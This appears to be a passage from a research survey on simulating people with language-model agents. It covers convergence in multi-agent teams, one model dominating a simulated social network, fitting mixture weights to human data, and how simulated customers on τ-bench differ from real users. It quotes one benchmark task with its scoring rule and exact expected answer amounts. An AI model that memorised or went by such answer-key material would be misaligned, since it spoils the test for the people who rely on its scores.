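The effect of contact between agents is easier to isolate when they first work alone. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave teams of agents 11 problems whose solutions a program can score, such as finding a short route through 50 cities. A mixed team used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a single-model team used only one of them. In some set-ups, the agents criticised or revised each other's solutions. In another, called Mixture-of-Agents, three agents worked separately and another model call combined their proposals.

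Mixing models did not always make the proposals more varied. On a problem named after Paul Erdős, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself, the scores of the mixed team's proposals were 2.2 times as far apart as those of a single-model team. On a problem that asks for a set of numbers whose differences cover every possible remainder, they were half as far apart, because the single model's own attempts varied so much.

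These ratios are based on scores, and two very different solutions can earn the same score. Ann and colleagues measured the distance between the solutions themselves. It averaged 0.315 between separate proposals from different models and 0.312 between separate attempts by one model, so mixing models added almost no diversity on average.

After the combining step, the mixed team's average distance fell to 0.229, below the average for one model's separate attempts. The model that was supposed to combine the proposals mostly chose one instead. On five of seven problems, it copied the best proposal in at least 80 percent of runs.

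Debates showed a similar loss. On the problem about differences between numbers, the distance between solutions at successive steps fell from 0.956 to 0.479 in mixed debates once the agents had read each other's full solutions, but only from 0.950 to 0.891 in single-model debates. Ann and colleagues interpret this as convergence, which fits the other results. However, the measure compares each step with the one before, so it would also fall if the agents simply stopped revising.

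They call the resulting loss of performance the *interaction tax*. Reading and revising each other's solutions tended to help teams of copies and to hurt mixed teams, which had more diversity to lose. The main tests used only five runs per condition, and Ann and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to open-ended dialogue. A simulated voter has less reason to give up an opinion after reading a well-written post than a solver has to adopt a better solution, but a language model playing that voter may give up the opinion anyway.

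### One agent that lists several answers

Keeping agents apart doesn't make their answers more diverse if they would all have said the same thing anyway. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of getting several answers from one model. They used 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if humans could read minds. For each question, the model first produced 2, 4, 8 or 16 perspectives, such as ethical, psychological and political ones.

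In the parallel method, each perspective went to a separate agent, which couldn't see the others' answers until the next round. In the serial method, the model answered from one perspective at a time and saw its earlier answers. In the third, the model was given all the perspectives in a single request and asked for one answer from each. All three methods ran for four rounds, so each produced the same number of answers from the same perspectives.

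The single request gave the highest Vendi scores on all three models tested (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B). The parallel agents gave the lowest, because their answers often overlapped. With 16 perspectives, they also cost about 8.5 times as much as the single request. When Cui and colleagues divided a fixed total number of answers among more agents, diversity mostly fell.

The parallel agents' diversity rose noticeably after the first round, when they could read earlier answers. In the survey test by Xu and colleagues and in the debates, diversity fell when agents interacted. The agents' task most likely explains the difference. Cui and colleagues' agents had to contribute another answer from their own perspective, so they could use earlier answers to see what to avoid. An agent that has to choose the best solution or reconsider its own opinion can use earlier answers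 to decide what to copy.

All the agents in this experiment ran on the same base model, so the results don't show that one model's list would beat a mixed-model population. But the list does provide an easy-to-produce baseline that a mixture should at least match. A list, like a distribution, can't replace a simulation, but it could supply the starting points. For example, an evaluator could ask a model for 16 different complaints in one request and give each to a separate simulated customer.

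### Mixing for accuracy and mixing for variety

Much of the research on combining models aims for one good answer, and its results are easy to misread as evidence about simulated populations. Mixture-of-Agents, for example, benefits from varied proposals only if they improve the final answer, and weaker models can lower the quality of the proposals. Combining several answers from the best available model therefore often works better than combining one answer from each of several models.

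On the Erdős problem, GPT-4o contributed most to the mixed team's accuracy but added no variety of its own. It gave the same trivial answer, a constant function, every time, and that answer happened to score best. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o working alone, with eight attempts per run, averaged 0.71 on this problem, while the mixed team averaged 0.57. Averaged over three problems, choosing the best proposal from a mixed team scored 0.188 higher than choosing the best from a single-model team, but the advantage was only 0.014 without the Erdős problem.

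Contact between agents can also improve an answer by making it less original. In one debate, an agent abandoned an unusual construction for a standard one after reading the other agent's solution, and the error score fell from 597 to 157. This kind of improvement helps someone who needs a solution, but it doesn't help the telephone company simulate customers. If a confused caller learns from the others to read the serial number off the right box, the test loses the caller who would have exposed the assistant's mistake.

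So an evaluator can't reject mixed-model populations because a single strong model wins on benchmarks, and can't justify them with benchmark gains either.

### Keeping agents apart before they talk

Ann and colleagues recommend that agents produce their proposals separately before any exchange, and the same order makes sense for simulated people. Working separately protects existing differences but can't create them, since Cui and colleagues found that answers produced in parallel still overlapped. An evaluator therefore needs to give the agents different models, different starting positions or both from the start.

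In some simulations, the agents don't need to interact with each other. The telephone company's customers call one at a time and don't hear each other, so they can be simulated separately. But they all talk to the same assistant, and its replies enter their prompts, which could make the customers more alike as their calls go on. Comparing the customers' first messages with their later ones would show whether this happens.

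A forum can't work that way, because its users have to read one another's posts. There, each agent could write down its opinion before it sees the feed, and the program could keep that text in the agent's memory. None of these experiments tested whether this slows convergence. Even if it doesn't, the evaluator can use the saved opinions as a baseline to tell whether the population was narrow from the start or became narrow through contact. The evaluator should then measure the distance between agents at each step, since the group's combined text can hide how far apart they are.

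What the agents see also affects whether they stay diverse. Ann and colleagues suggest sharing scores or short descriptions of a method instead of complete solutions, though they haven't tested which works best. But in the guessing game, even a single number was enough to make the agents more alike. Limiting what agents see also makes the simulation less realistic if real users read full posts. A forum test that depends on how people react to each other's words would lose much of its value if the agents read only summaries.

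Another option is to run several separate groups, each on a different model, and compare their results. Single-model groups remained recognisable for 1,000 rounds, so this would preserve differences that might disappear in a mixed group. The comparison also shows whether a conclusion, such as one about the effect of a moderation rule, depends on the base model. But agents on different models never interact, so the evaluator learns nothing about how they would influence one another.

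Diversity does not have to stay constant, because real people influence each other. A simulated forum where nobody ever changes their mind would be as unrealistic as one where everybody soon agrees. Before trying to slow convergence, an evaluator needs to know how quickly real people converge in the same situation.

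## Experiments on balance: when one model dominates a mixed population

A group of agents can stay diverse even when the agents on one base model write most of the posts or get most of the replies. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how much one model dominates in these ways on their simulated social network when every model has the same number of agents.

### Five models on one social network

Roytburg and Ippolito used five open models with roughly 20 to 32 billion parameters, each from a different developer: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Mistral's Magistral Small and Z.ai's GLM-4-32B. They ran 214 networks, of which 100 mixed two models, 90 mixed three and 24 mixed four. Each model in a network had ten agents, so networks had 20, 30 or 40 agents.

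The personas came from Moltbook, a forum whose users are AI agents. Each prompt contained a Moltbook account's name, its description of itself and up to five of its old posts. One account, for example, specialises in security audits and market tips. The prompts never revealed which model an agent ran on.

Rotating the models between equal groups of personas kept any one model from benefiting from more interesting personas. Roytburg and Ippolito also had every agent publish one post before the first step, so that no model gained from posting first on an empty site. The program ranked posts by comments and recency but added different random noise for each agent, which kept the agents from concentrating on the same few posts. It also hid comment counts.

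The last control was a temporary posting ban. If the agents on one model exceeded their share of all posts by more than 5 percentage points, they could only comment until the share came down. In a small test without the ban, agents on GLM-4 wrote 74 to 83 percent of all posts and, in a three-model network, also received the most comments. With the ban, agents on gpt-oss received the most comments. So a model can dominate by posting more or by drawing more responses to each post, and the site's rules partly determine which model dominates.

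### Measuring who comments on whom

To measure the response, Roytburg and Ippolito compare the comments that one model's agents leave on another's posts with what random commenting would produce. They call the result excess engagement, or H. For comments from agents on model X to agents on model Y,

H = (observed share of all comments) / (expected share) − 1

expected share = (n_X / n) × (n_Y / (n − 1))

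where n_X and n_Y are the numbers of agents on each model and n is the size of the network. When X and Y are the same model, n_Y − 1 replaces n_Y, because comments on an agent's own posts don't count.

Suppose a network has 20 agents, ten on model X and ten on model Y, and they write 500 comments. The expected share of comments from agents on X to posts by agents on Y is 10/20 × 10/19, or 26.3 percent, which is about 132 comments. If agents on X leave 171 comments on those posts, the observed share is 34.2 percent and H is 0.342 / 0.263 − 1, or +0.30, which means they did so 30 percent more than chance would predict. A value of zero means no preference, and a negative value means avoidance.

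In the two-model and three-model networks, agents on all five models commented on posts by gpt-oss agents more than expected, with an average H of +0.39. In 94 percent of the 94 networks that included gpt-oss, its agents received more comments per agent than those on any other model. On average, they received 1.42 times their fair share. In the two-model networks, they made up half of the agents and received 65 percent of all comments.

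Agents on every model, including Magistral, commented less than expected on posts by Magistral agents. The rotation ran the same personas on different models, and they received an average of 11.5 comments per post when running on gpt-oss and 8.9 when running on Magistral.

The evidence for gpt-oss's advantage is stronger than the evidence for Magistral's last place. H depends on the total number of comments, so a model can score badly because its agents post rarely. Agents on GLM-4 received fewer comments per post than those on Magistral in networks of every size, although adjusting for post length changed this in the larger networks. A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the network. Magistral came last in 23 of the 24 main four-model networks, which did not include Gemma, but Gemma came last in 30 of the 39 further four-model networks that included it. An evaluator therefore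 can't look up which models are "unpopular" and exclude them.

The feed ranks posts with more comments higher, but this doesn't seem to have made a small early lead grow. The average H from other models' agents to gpt-oss fell from +0.50 in the first quarter of the comments to +0.25 in the last. The feed did affect Qwen agents' preference for gpt-oss. The preference disappeared when Roytburg and Ippolito removed the random noise, so that all agents saw the same ranking, and it grew when the feed was almost random.

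### How much depends on the model and how much on the persona

Roytburg and Ippolito then tested how well an agent's base model or persona predicts its comments per post, a measure that doesn't automatically rise when an agent posts more. In two-model networks, the base model explained 10.2 percent of the variance and the persona 8.6 percent. With three models, the figures were 15.6 and 7.0 percent, and with four, 31.7 and 5.6 percent.

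These figures somewhat overstate how much the persona explains. There were 43 personas but only five models, so a statistical fit has many more chances to pick up random patterns among personas. On agents left out of the fit, the base model explained 7 percent with two models, 15 percent with three and 32 percent with four, while the persona explained 7, 3 and −7 percent. The negative figure means that predicting from the persona was worse than guessing the average. The base model and the persona were therefore about equally informative with two models, and the base model clearly mattered more with three or four.

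The base model seems to matter more as models are added, but this trend could simply reflect how often gpt-oss, the most popular model, took part. It was in 40 of the 100 two-model networks, 54 of the 90 three-model networks and all 24 of the four-model networks. This can be checked because Roytburg and Ippolito repeated the analysis five times, each time leaving out every network that contained a particular model.

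| Networks left out | Two models: explained by base model | Two models: explained by persona | Three models: explained by base model | Three models: explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| With gpt-oss | 11.7% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| With Magistral | 25.2% | 9.2% | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| With Qwen | 6.2% | 12.4% | 19.2% | 14.2% |
| With GLM-4 | 2.3% | 13.3% | 10.7% | 9.0% |
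| With Gemma | 8.1% | 7.8% | 18.9% | 6.8% |

Without gpt-oss, the base model's share falls slightly, instead of rising, when the mixture goes from two models to three. The base model still explains more than the persona in seven of the ten reduced comparisons, so the effect doesn't come from one model alone, but its size depends heavily on which models are in the mixture. Roytburg and Ippolito emphasise a broader measure that also counts which other models were in the network, and it explains more than the persona in every comparison. That comparison isn't fair, because the broader measure also picks up differences between whole networks, such as how much their agents comment overall.

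### What the agents' texts reveal

Roytburg and Ippolito trained a simple classifier on the words and letter patterns in 145,090 posts and comments to identify which of the five models had written each one. It was right 92 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time for personas that weren't in its training data. Agents on GLM-4 often wrote that something "resonates deeply", while those on Gemma told others to "stop trying" and those on gpt-oss mentioned audit trails.

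A similar classifier identified the persona 33 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for guessing among the 43 personas, so the agents were clearly following their personas. The score was low partly because a single comment contains little information about its author. When Roytburg and Ippolito combined all of an agent's posts and used only word patterns, a classifier recognised the model in 80 percent of cases and the persona in 73 percent. With one set of embeddings that captures meaning, the persona was slightly easier to recognise than the model (83 against 79 percent), while with embeddings that capture mostly style, the model was much easier to recognise (76 against 22 percent). On this evidence, the persona largely determines what an agent writes about and the base model determines how it writes.

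The length and style of posts also account for most of gpt-oss's advantage. Once the analysis included them, knowing an agent's base model improved the prediction of comments by less than one percentage point. Agents on gpt-oss wrote long posts, and adjusting for length cut their lead in half, for example from 0.90 to 0.46 standard deviations above the average agent in four-model networks. A length limit might remove part of the imbalance, but Roytburg and Ippolito didn't test one.

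### Equal numbers without equal influence

Suppose the telephone company simulates its customer forum to see how customers would react to a price rise. It runs half of the agents on gpt-oss and half on another model, and the gpt-oss agents draw 65 percent of the comments, as they did on average in the two-model networks. Their complaints then get almost twice as much discussion as those of the other half.

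Rotating the models over several runs keeps such differences between models from looking like differences between groups of people. But in every run, half of the agents still get most of the attention because of the model they run on.

The company could put fewer agents on gpt-oss. At 65 percent of the comments, each gpt-oss agent receives about 1.86 times as many as an agent on the other model. In a network of 7 gpt-oss agents and 13 others, the two groups would receive about the same number of comments in total, if each agent kept receiving them at the same rate. But the unequal numbers also change the mean and variance of the group's opinions, so an evaluator may have to choose between giving each model the same number of agents and giving each model the same share of comments.

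Unequal attention is a problem here because it depends on which model runs each agent, a technical choice that has no counterpart in the population being simulated. Inequality alone wouldn't be a fault, since a few people get most of the replies on real forums too.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to simulations of people. The models were fairly small, and Roytburg and Ippolito tested none of the leading commercial ones. AI agents wrote the material for the personas, much of it about technology and finance, which may have suited gpt-oss's tendency to bring up audits and cryptography. If the personas were more alike than a cross-section of the public, the study would also have underestimated the persona's share of the variance. It had no human forum for comparison, so we don't know how much of the variance in comments personas should explain. The study also counted comments rather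 than changes of opinion, and an agent that attracts many replies may not persuade anyone.

### Weights that fit human data

With data on how people behave, an evaluator can calculate the weights instead of making them equal. Suppose 70 percent of real customers' messages are curt. An agent with a curt persona writes curt messages 80 percent of the time, and one with a chatty persona 20 percent of the time. The weight w on the curt persona should satisfy

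0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.7

which gives w = 0.83. The fitted weight isn't the share of curt people in the population, because it also compensates for agents that play their personas imperfectly.

*Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole texts. Its method, Mixture of Personas, starts with a collection of human writing, such as film reviews. It groups the texts by meaning into 100 clusters, and a language model summarises each cluster as a persona. It also keeps 1,000 of the texts as examples for the prompt.

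A small neural network then assigns two sets of weights. One gives the probability of choosing each persona for a particular task, so that reviews of an art-house film can come more often from critics than reviews of an action film do. The other gives the probability of pairing each example with that persona. The probability of a text y in response to a task x is

p(y) = Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ p(y | persona k, example j, x)

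where πₖ is the weight of persona k, Ωₖⱼ is the weight of example j for that persona, and the last term is the probability that the base model would write exactly this text with that prompt.

Training adjusts the weights to make the real human texts as probable as possible, without changing the base model. If a persona and example make the base model likely to write what a real reviewer wrote, their weights rise. The program removes the text being predicted from the list of examples so that the base model can't copy it. With 100 personas and 1,000 examples, each text would require 100,000 calculations, so the program evaluates only the four combinations with the highest current weights. To simulate a new person, it draws a persona and an example according to the weights and has the base model respond.

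With Llama 3 8B as the base model, Bui and colleagues compared 5,000 generated texts with human ones on each of four collections of reviews and news. Their main measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the centre and spread of the two sets of embeddings, and lower is better. On news articles, Mixture of Personas scored 0.95 and the best competing method scored 1.98. Without the human examples in the prompt, its score rose to 3.69, so most of the realism came from showing the model real writing. When the program picked personas at random and matched examples to them by similarity, instead of using fitted weights, the score was 1.81. That simpler version reproduced the human level of diversity about as well as the full method, so fitting the weights mainly improved which kinds of text appeared rather than how varied they were.

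### Adding the variation from outside the model

*CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses human data differently. It has one language model supply a typical answer and trains a much smaller model to supply the differences between people.

The program first draws a profile for each simulated person, with attributes such as age, gender and occupation. The language model, Gemma 3 12B, answers the question eight times, and the program combines these into one reference answer. The small model reads the question and the profile and generates what Lin and colleagues call a belief bias, which is how far this person's answer should be from the reference. For numerical answers,

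answer = reference answer + belief bias + random noise

If the language model rates a comment's offensiveness at 2 out of 5 and the small model gives one person a bias of +1.1, that person's rating is about 3.1. During training, the language model stays fixed while the small model learns biases that bring the simulated answers close to those of real people with the same profiles.

Lin and colleagues tested CrowdLLM on 263 people's ratings of offensive comments, training on 80 percent and testing on the rest. They measured the average distance that simulated ratings would have to move to match the human distribution. CrowdLLM's distance was 0.51 points, compared with 0.78 for Gemma with varied personas and 1.13 for Gemma without them. The persona method had no training on human ratings, so the small model alone is a fairer comparison. Its distance was 0.79, which shows that the language model's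 reference answer helps.

The results on voting are less impressive. In data from Zurich, 180 participants each chose 5 of 24 public projects. In the test group, CrowdLLM's vote counts were off by an average of 4 votes per project, compared with 5 for random choices and 10 for Gemma with personas. Gemma's votes were evidently so concentrated that random choices were more accurate.

CrowdLLM seems to need little data. When it was trained on the answers of 1 percent of the training participants, about 100 ratings, its average error was close to that of the fully trained version. But in the offensiveness data, 1 percent of the training participants is about two people. Their answers may be enough to correct the average rating, but two people are too few to show how a whole population varies. The method also works only on answers that a program can shift, such as ratings and choices, so it can't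 add a belief bias to a forum post.

### What fitting requires, and whether it works across models

Both methods need human data on the same kind of task. Mixture of Personas also needs the base model's probability for each human text, which providers of commercial models often don't disclose. Any fitted weights need to be tested on data not used to fit them, because with enough agents, the weights can match almost any set of answers by chance.

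*Prompts to Proxies* fits weights for up to 300 simulated survey respondents on 85 percent of a survey's questions, with a penalty that removes most of the respondents, and then predicts the answers to the other questions. On a survey about science, the typical error was about 18 percentage points with equal weights and 9 with fitted weights. The weighted respondents don't have to resemble the target population individually. Once the weights had been refitted, respondents created for the United States predicted answers from Hong Kong better on average than respondents created for Hong Kong, but they did worse on many of the questions where the two places differ most.

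None of these three methods mixes base models within a population. Bui and colleagues fitted weights on Llama and transferred them to Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, running each model separately. The weights worked at least as well on those two models, as measured by the Fréchet distance. *Prompts to Proxies* also compared several base models one at a time, as did Lin and colleagues.

Bang and colleagues fitted weights to combine different models' estimates of survey percentages, not to mix simulated people. Even the best combination, fitted on six survey programmes and tested on a seventh, was barely more accurate than the best single model. Adding a second model to a stronger one typically improved accuracy by 2.7 percent, hardly more than asking the same model twice did.

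When models share most of their errors, fitting for accuracy can also undo the mixture. Suppose one model's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points and another's by 6, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × 5 × 6 = 24, and the most accurate weight on the better model is

(6² − 24) / (5² + 6² − 2 × 24) = 12/13

or 92 percent. The combined error is 4.99 points, practically the same as the better model's. An evaluator who wants several models in the population therefore has to fit the spread of behaviour as well as the averages, or set a minimum weight for each model.

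The search by Xu and colleagues comes closer to fitting a mixed population. It found assignments of models to countries that improved both diversity and the match with human answers. But those agents answered separately, so the fitted weights don't reflect which agents other agents will respond to. A population that matches human answers at the start can therefore still become unbalanced on a forum.

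### Assigning, rotating and checking models

The procedure below combines the controls from the social network study with fitted weights. None of these studies tests it as a whole.

1. Run each candidate model alone on a sample of the personas. Drop models that ignore their personas, and keep a second model only if its agents do something that the first model's agents don't.

2. Set the weights. If there are human data on the task, fit the weights on one part and test them on the rest. If not, use equal weights and treat them as an assumption.

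3. Divide the personas into groups with a similar mix of ages, opinions and other attributes that matter to the evaluation. Assign one model to each group, and keep every agent on its model for the whole run.

4. Rotate the models between the groups. With three equally weighted models, three runs are enough for every persona to run on every model:

| | Personas 1–20 | Personas 21–40 | Personas 41–60 |
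|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| Run 2 | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| Run 3 | Model C | Model A | Model B |

5. Repeat the whole rotation with different random seeds, because the results of single runs vary. With unequal weights, the groups differ in size, so reassign the personas at random for each run instead.

6. If the agents interact, have each one post before the first step, and record the model and persona behind every text. Run the simulation with and without a limit on each model's share of the posts. The limit stops one model from flooding the site, but it also removes differences in activity that a real forum would have.

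7. For each model, divide its share of the comments by its share of the agents. Then compare comments per post, which separates popular posts from frequent posting, and check how much of the variance the base model and the persona each explain. If one model's agents are consistently far above their share, try a length limit or fewer agents on that model, and measure again.

8. Recalculate the main result for each model assignment, and again with each model left out.

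The last check matters most for the evaluator's decision. If a moderation rule reduces insults in all three rotations and with any one model removed, it matters less that one model's agents drew too many comments. If the rule works only when model A plays the angry users, the effect depends on how model A plays that role, and the evaluator should report this with the results.

Simulated customers who call an assistant one at a time can't crowd one another out, so the steps about posts and comments don't apply. Each model's share of the customers still affects the score. If an assistant solves 90 percent of cases when model A plays the customer and 60 percent when model B does, an equal mixture gives 75 percent, and a mixture with 80 percent model A gives 84 percent. Without human data to justify either mixture, the evaluator should report the two rates separately.

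## Simulated users compared with real users in tests of AI agents

Researchers can use customer-service tests to compare simulated customers directly with real people, because a person can take the simulated customer's place while the task, the assistant and the automated scoring rule stay the same. The largest such comparison found that most general-purpose models are easier customers than real people, and that many of these models share some of the same faults.

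### How τ-bench works

For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues built two fictional companies, a shop and an airline. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. The assistant can use the tools and read the policy. The user simulator receives an instruction, hidden from the assistant, that describes the customer and their goal. It sees the conversation but not the assistant's tool calls.

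In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also described as in debt, sad and "very brief". The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the assistant has to work out both savings and then return the bottle, which saves more.

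The conversation continues until the simulator sends a stop signal. A program then calculates

reward = (database correct) × (information correct)

where each factor is 0 or 1. The database has to match the only correct final state exactly, and the assistant's messages have to contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. If the assistant returns the bottle but mentions only one amount, the reward is 1 × 0 = 0.

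The simulator's behaviour can change this result. If the simulator never mentions that Mei wants the larger saving, the assistant may fail even if it makes no mistakes. If the simulator explains everything in its opening message, the assistant has less to find out.

Yao and colleagues also repeat each task to measure consistency. GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but fewer than 25 percent on every one of eight attempts. The repeated runs use the same instruction and the same user model, so they test how an assistant handles variation in one simulator's wording, not different kinds of customer.

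The benchmark has since gained other domains, including telephone support, where customers have their own tools. *J-tau* (2026) points out that even after revisions, the benchmark contains some tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome. Comparisons on the same tasks are therefore more reliable than absolute scores.

### 451 people and 31 simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults to play the customers in all 165 shop and airline tasks, with three people doing each task. Then 31 base models played the same customers: 18 commercial models, 9 open ones and 4 trained to simulate users or sound human. The assistant ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

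The assistant succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations when people played the customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent of the time, and less often with the four specialised models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rate with the specialised models to those models' difficulty in following complex role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

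The simulated customers also wrote differently:

| Behaviour | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o: 1.0% |
| Messages with polite phrases | 15.3% | GPT-4o: 49.0% |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o: 14.6%; UserLM-8B: 3.0% |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B: 10.6% |
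| Messages proposing a different approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o: 19.1%; CoSER-8B: 16.5% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those. The assistant couldn't find the account, and the participant later didn't know which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and said without being asked that it didn't have the order number. Its conversation took three customer messages, compared with eight for the human participant.

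People also pushed back more. When the assistant looked up the wrong flight booking, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help, and agreed to add bags to the booking even though the assistant had just said it was for a different route. The study counts complaints and changes of approach across all messages, not just those that follow a mistake, so the counts describe a general difference in manner and can't show how often a simulator lets an error pass.

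Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that these differences create an "easy mode" for the assistant. That is plausible, but they didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so the study can't show which difference raises the success rate. The gap between simulated users and real customers could also be larger than the one they measured, because their participants were acting out someone else's problem and a language model screened out conversations in which participants hadn't followed the instructions well enough.

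Simulators also rate the assistant too highly. When GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the assistant seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. Its ratings of whether the assistant had completed the task were slightly lower than the participants' ratings.

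The program's results also differed from the participants' own judgments. Participants said that 70.6 percent of the conversations the program marked as failed were successful, and that 33 percent of those it marked as passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. A simulator that reproduced the 63.6 percent exactly would therefore match people on the program's score, but not necessarily on whether they were satisfied.

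### How the User-Sim Index combines the differences

Zhou, Sun and colleagues summarise the comparison in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six components describe behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each component averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. For a measure with the value M for the simulator and H for people,

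similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Polite messages made up 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3 percent of the human ones. Dividing twice the smaller percentage by the sum of the two, then multiplying by 100, gives a score of about 48 (100 × 30.6 / 64.3). Short messages made up 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0 percent of the human ones, which gives a score of about 7.

The fifth component compares success rates. The researchers divide the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measure the gap between success rates with simulated and human customers at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Suppose an assistant succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones with simulated customers, but on 70 and 50 percent with people. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks,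 both overall rates are 60 percent, but the ECE is 0.20.

The last component, ratings, is 100 × (1 − the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings), with each scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The index is then

(style + information + clarification + reactions + 100 × (1 − ECE) + ratings) / 6

Of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 76.0, and the lowest scored 46.9. DeepSeek-V3.1's score is the average of six scores that ranged from 45.1 to 88.1. Comparing the three groups of human participants with one another gave a score of 92.7.

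A simulator can have a low index and still produce realistic success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error of 0.081 equalled the error between groups of people. The gap in overall success rates can't exceed the calibration error, so the assistant's success rate with this simulator was within about 8 percentage points of its rate with real users. An evaluator who only needs a realistic pass rate might prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, whose calibration error was 0.119.

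A high index doesn't guarantee that simulated users behave like real ones, either. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty users lower scores. The measures they adapted from the Sim2Real study detected none of the ten, and those from three other studies detected five or six. The test applied the Sim2Real measures well outside customer service, to users asking for websites, games and designs. It still suggests that evaluators should read some of the conversations instead of relying on one number.

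### Whether the 31 simulators together cover the human range

A mixture of models might cover what no single model covers if each model had different faults. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did not pool their simulators, but the component scores are partial evidence of whether a mixture would help.

| Component | People | Best of 31 simulators | Worst of 31 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 (Qwen3-235B) | 22.1 |
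| Information | 97.9 | 88.9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 19.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 (GPT-5-mini) | 38.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 88.1 (GPT-5.1) | 43.3 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 78.3 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 61.6 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.081 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.339 |

Each row has a different best model. A hypothetical simulator that combined all six best results would have an index of about 82, well below the human score of 92.7. Most of the remaining gap comes from communication style and ratings, where every model is far from people.

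A real mixture could do better or worse than this imaginary one, depending on the direction of the models' errors. GPT-4o expresses uncertainty too often and UserLM-8B too rarely. If GPT-4o played 37 percent of the customers and UserLM-8B the rest, the average rate would be 0.37 × 14.6 + 0.63 × 3.0, or about 7.3 percent, which matches the human rate. But UserLM-8B also expresses certainty too often, so its customers alone would raise the share of messages expressing certainty to at least 0.63 × 10.6, or 6.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for people.

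When all the models err in the same direction, no mixing weights can correct the average. The similarity score does not show the direction of an error, since a simulator that is polite half as often as people gets the same 67 points as one that is polite twice as often. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe politeness, long messages and volunteering details as general patterns among the simulators. On the available evidence, the models share these faults but differ in how they express uncertainty, so mixing them is more likely to help with uncertainty than with politeness.

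Even a mixture with the right averages might not cover the range of real customers' behavior, because the index doesn't measure whether each real customer has a simulated counterpart. Nobody has tested whether a mixture of these 31 models covers that range.

Simulated users show some of the same habits outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and lessons. Except in gift planning, the simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, while people tended to work step by step.

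Telling a model to behave more like a person can make some of its behavior more realistic and some less. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human figure of 11 percent. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

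### Changing only the user model

An assistant's score can depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the user model. The assistant's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 8.9-percentage-point gap between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not just noise, although each figure comes from only three runs.

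In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found larger differences with newer models. They tested an assistant running on GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks, with seven models simulating the user. The assistant's average success rate across four domains ranged from 64.4 percent with GPT-5.4-mini as the user to 79.6 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the shop tasks alone, it ranged from 58.8 to 88.6 percent.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulator followed its instructions, separately from whether it resembled a person. The most common fault was giving information before the assistant asked for it. When this happened, the assistant's success rate was on average 4.3 points lower, although successful conversations took about one fewer tool call. At least for a strong assistant, the lower success rate casts some doubt on the idea that simulated customers are easy because they disclose information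 early. Abandoning or changing the goal was rarer but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

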